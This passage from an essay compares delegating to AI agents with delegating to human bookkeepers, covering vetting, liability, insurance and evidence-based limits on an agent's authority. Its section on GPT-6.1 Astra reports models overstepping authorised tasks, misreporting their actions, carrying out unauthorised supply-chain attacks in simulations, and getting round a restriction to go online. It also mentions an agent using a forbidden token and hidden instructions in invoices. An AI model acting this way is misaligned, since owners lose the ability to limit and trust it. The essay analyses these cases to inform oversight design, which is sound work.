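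Each of these safeguards is weak alone. Background checks missed the Akhter twins' convictions, and a lawsuit comes after the money has gone. If the bookkeeper's job and reputation are worth $100,000 to them, the threat of dismissal is a strong reason not to steal $2,000 but a weak one not to steal $5 million. Conscience and the fear of prison help, but even with people, many firms don't rely on earned trust alone and still require two signatures on large payments.

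*Accountable partial understanding* argues that software agents lack four of the arrangements that institutions built over centuries to make delegating to people tolerable. A colleague who signs off on a change is responsible for it by default, and others can question or punish them. Meetings and audits run at the pace of human work, but agents produce more than reviewers can absorb. An outsider has to deceive a colleague to influence them, and firms train staff to resist deception, whereas anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to steer it. People also usually let others know when a task is beyond them.

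The paper argues this without measurements and doesn't claim that delegating to people is safe. A firm can also supply some of what is missing, for instance by making a named employee accountable for the agent's payments. Shajari sorts human controls in a similar way, saying that separation of duties can become an independent approval in software, but professional duty and the hope of promotion have no straightforward equivalent.

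### Vetting and probation for an agent

An agent is easier to vet than a person in some respects. The firm can test it on thousands of old invoices before giving it any access, and few job applicants would agree to a test that long. Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* that researchers can run experiments on agents that they couldn't run on people, and that developers can make agents record their own activity automatically. Firms that use the same model could also pool their experience, so the model's record could grow much faster than any bookkeeper's.

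But an agent's record may not apply to the agent the firm is using now. A bookkeeper with ten honest years behind them is the same person in the eleventh. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the agent will then behave differently under the same name and login. New instructions, tools or stored memories can also change its behaviour. The firm's evidence therefore applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools, and an update can make much of it useless. Refusing updates would keep the record relevant, but the firm would also miss fixes for known faults.

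With certificates, organisations might not each have to vet every agent themselves. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider who should decide whether a customer's agent may operate the customer's account on an online platform, such as a shop or a booking site. Customers and developers have little reason to invest in useful agents if the platform can refuse any of them, but if customers can use any agent they like, other people bear some of the risk.

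Under their compromise, the platform couldn't turn an agent away merely for being automated if it met verifiable requirements. For example, the customer must have authorised the agent and be able to revoke its access, and the agent must keep records, take no more data than it needs and stay within request limits. The platform could still refuse any agent that didn't meet the requirements. This did better than either extreme in the paper's simulations, but they only illustrate a theoretical model. A certificate of this kind would also be better evidence that an organisation can audit and stop an agent than that the agent won't be fooled by a forged invoice.

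### Pay, penalties and dismissal

Kolt divides the usual remedies for an unreliable delegate into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and finds that all three fit AI agents poorly.

A bonus can't motivate an AI agent unless its developer builds it to value its own wealth. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the same conflict of interest that such incentives are meant to resolve. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom would have something to lose by misbehaving, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Many of an agent's failures also come from incompetence, such as being unable to read an unfamiliar invoice, which rewards and threats won't fix.

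Monitoring takes a lot of work when agents act faster than people can follow. An organisation can assign other agents to watch them, but Kolt warns that those agents have the same weaknesses, and that people may relax because they believe those agents are watching.

A firm that dismisses a careless bookkeeper gets rid of the person whose judgement failed. It can shut down an AI agent in a second, but if it then starts another instance on the same model, it has in effect rehired the same bookkeeper. Copies at other firms also carry on as before. To dismiss an agent effectively, the firm has to stop using the model or get the developer to correct it. Kolt adds that stopping may be too disruptive where important work depends on the agent.

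Unlike the agent, its developer has customers and a reputation to lose. Much of the apparent trust in an agent is trust in the developer that trained it, and the firm using the agent can at least switch to another developer.

### Who pays for the damage

An agent has no assets, so somebody else has to bear any loss it causes. If the invoice agent pays a thief, the firm loses its own money and can recover it only from an insurer, the thief or whoever supplied the agent. If the agent sends one supplier's prices to a competitor, that supplier may also have a claim.

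Gabison and Xian set out several grounds for such a claim under American law. The firm might be liable for negligent selection if it chose the agent without reasonable care, or for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent. Under vicarious liability, employers can also be liable for harm their employees do in the course of the job, even if the employer wasn't careless. That rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors, and courts decide who is a contractor by looking at the contract and how much control the firm had. A court could also treat the agent as a product and hold its maker liable for a defect, in some cases even if the maker had been careful.

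Kolt warns that under a rule based on control, a firm might escape liability by supervising its agent less. He would instead ask which party could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to put it right. With a forged invoice, the firm could have checked the account number against its supplier file, and the developer could have trained the model to flag suspicious invoices more often, so a court would still have to divide liability between them. The parties could agree their shares in advance by contract, but Gabison and Xian think lawmakers and courts must first clarify who is liable when there is no contract.

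Insurance against theft by bookkeepers works well because insurers can estimate how often it happens from many years of claims. No current AI model has been in use long enough to provide that history. Many policyholders may also suffer losses at once, since one hidden instruction could cause the same model to fail at thousands of them in a week. An insurer that can't estimate the chance of a loss may well insist on limiting its size, which would mean narrowing the agent's access.

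Liability gives the developer and the firm reasons to be careful, and it compensates some victims. It affects the agent only through what those companies decide to do.

### Power that shrinks when the evidence stops applying

Shajari's proposal, assurance-conditioned authorization, is a more exact version of earned power. The owner sets a ceiling that the agent can never exceed or raise. Below it, the agent's current power depends on the evidence for its safety, such as test results, and on the owner's rules for how much power that evidence justifies. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

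$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \land \text{Applicable}(e,X_t)$$

where X is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is still sound and in date. It is applicable if present conditions match those in which somebody gathered it.

In Shajari's trading example, the owner sets a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and on the evidence so far the agent may place live orders of up to $10,000 without asking. When the market moves outside the conditions of the tests, the test results are still valid but don't cover the new conditions. The system then cuts the maximum order to $1,000 and withdraws live trading, so the agent can only propose orders in a simulated account, and a person must approve them. When the market returns to conditions like those in the tests, the agent gets its former power back.

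To stop the agent acting on an outdated approval, every approval carries the version number of the agent's authority, which changes whenever the authority does. In a test, the software rejected an order approved under version 1 because version 2 was in force, and the order never reached the broker. Replacing the agent's model also reduced its authority, because the old evidence was about a different model. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly left the agent's authority unchanged.

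Someone has to decide how much power a given set of test results justifies. When Shajari gave the same facts to a system with a more tolerant owner's rules, the agent kept its permission to trade live, with a limit of $5,000.

The evaluation tested Shajari's own prototype in one field, with a simulated broker and controlled changes. It didn't include any organisation using the system. The tests covered cutting and restoring an agent's power, but not an agent gradually earning more than it started with, which matters most to anyone who wants an agent's power to depend on how much it is trusted.

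Shajari describes how an agent might earn standing power, by comparison with a new employee. The agent would begin in a simulation or with small limits, and would advance on evidence it can't alter, such as protected logs, hidden tests and human review. It could ask for more power but couldn't judge whether it had earned it. But somebody has to specify in advance which conditions each test depends on, and then notice when they change. A market crash is easy to notice, but a forger's new trick could go undetected until the first losses came to light, and the agent would keep its full power until then.

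### A model that got better at its work and worse at its limits

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count. OpenAI confirmed the decision but gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters.

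The case gives some support to those who would measure trustworthiness first, because OpenAI looked for the problem, found it and held the model back before customers gave it any power. But it also shows that a track record can mislead. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits. A firm that gave more power to agents that finished more of their work would have been inclined to give more to this one.

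The two changes may be connected. The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is done, and Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Users want an agent that doesn't give up at the first error message, but the agent at PocketOS kept going and found a token it was never supposed to use.

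The inaccurate reports are at least as serious for anyone relying on an agent's track record. If a firm judges agents by their own accounts of their work, an agent that leaves out its oversteps will seem to have earned more trust than one that admits them. Nick Leeson's trading also looked better than it was because he controlled the books. The evidence for a promotion therefore has to come from logs that the agent doesn't write or edit.

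A good record for one version is also weak evidence about the next. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found a similar change in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others depend on.

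Supervision during a trial period has limits as well. Mint reports that on 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, got round a restriction that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run.

### How much a clean record can justify

A little arithmetic shows how slowly good behaviour earns large amounts of power. Suppose the invoice agent has completed n weekly payment runs without a serious failure. If its chance of failure in each run were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians therefore often treat 3/n as roughly the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. If a failure costs the whole of a run's spending limit, K, the expected loss could be as high as

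$$52 \times \frac{3}{n} \times K$$

a year. If the firm will accept an expected loss of up to $30,000 a year, it can raise the limit as follows.

| Clean weekly runs | Time taken | Highest plausible chance of failure per run | Largest limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 year | 5.8% | $10,000 |
| 260 | 5 years | 1.2% | $50,000 |
| 26,000 | 500 years | 0.01% | $5 million |

These limits are cautious, because the true failure rate is probably lower than the highest plausible one. Even so, no firm could wait long enough for its own agent to earn authority over $5 million this way. If 500 firms used the same agent and shared their records, they would reach 26,000 runs in one year. The pooled records would help only if the model stayed the same, the firms used it in the same way and the next year's invoices were of the same kinds.

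Rare attacks are unlikely to appear in the record. If one invoice in 10,000 is a skilled forgery, an agent that has processed 3,000 invoices, nearly two years' work, has about a 74% chance of never having seen one. A long run of honest small payments is also weak evidence of how a delegate would respond to a larger temptation. A bookkeeper who has never taken $20 from petty cash hasn't been tested with an unwatched chance to take $5 million.

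The firm can make up for this with staged tests, and it can give an agent far more of them than a bookkeeper would sit through, perhaps 1,000 forged invoices in an afternoon. But a forger can keep changing the wording after the tests end, and an agent that behaves well in a test may not behave well in real work.

A firm can avoid most of this guesswork by giving the agent less power. For example, a token that authorises only 30 named payments limits the loss whether or not the agent deserves the firm's trust.

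Narrow access helps little, however, when the job requires broad discretion. While an agent has wide access to find out why payments have stopped, the firm is relying on its judgement. The firm can judge it by only a few things, including its record on earlier faults, its results in staged emergencies and the developer's willingness to accept liability.

### Earning a larger loan

The two approaches fit together if a good record earns the agent larger or broader grants of access that still expire. The invoice agent might start by drafting payments, then get tokens for runs of up to $2,000, and reach $10,000 after a year without problems and passing a test with forged invoices. Each increase would be based on logs kept by the payment system, and the owner's ceiling would stay the same however well the agent did.

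A firm could also promote an agent separately for each kind of power. A record of paying a thousand invoices correctly is some evidence that an agent can be trusted to pay invoices, but very little evidence that it should be allowed to change suppliers' bank details. When the vendor replaces the model, the firm would return the agent to small runs until it had passed the tests again. Treating a bookkeeper this way would be harsh and might lead them to resign, but the firm doesn't face that risk with an agent.

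A firm has less reason to let an agent keep its access between tasks as a reward, since the agent loses almost nothing by requesting access that software grants automatically. The decision is harder for people and vendors, because they have reputations and assets, and requesting access slows them down. A firm might reasonably let a bookkeeper who has worked there for ten years keep a login that it would never leave with an agent. It should still limit how much that login can pay out, since a thief who steals the password gets the same access without having earned the firm's trust.
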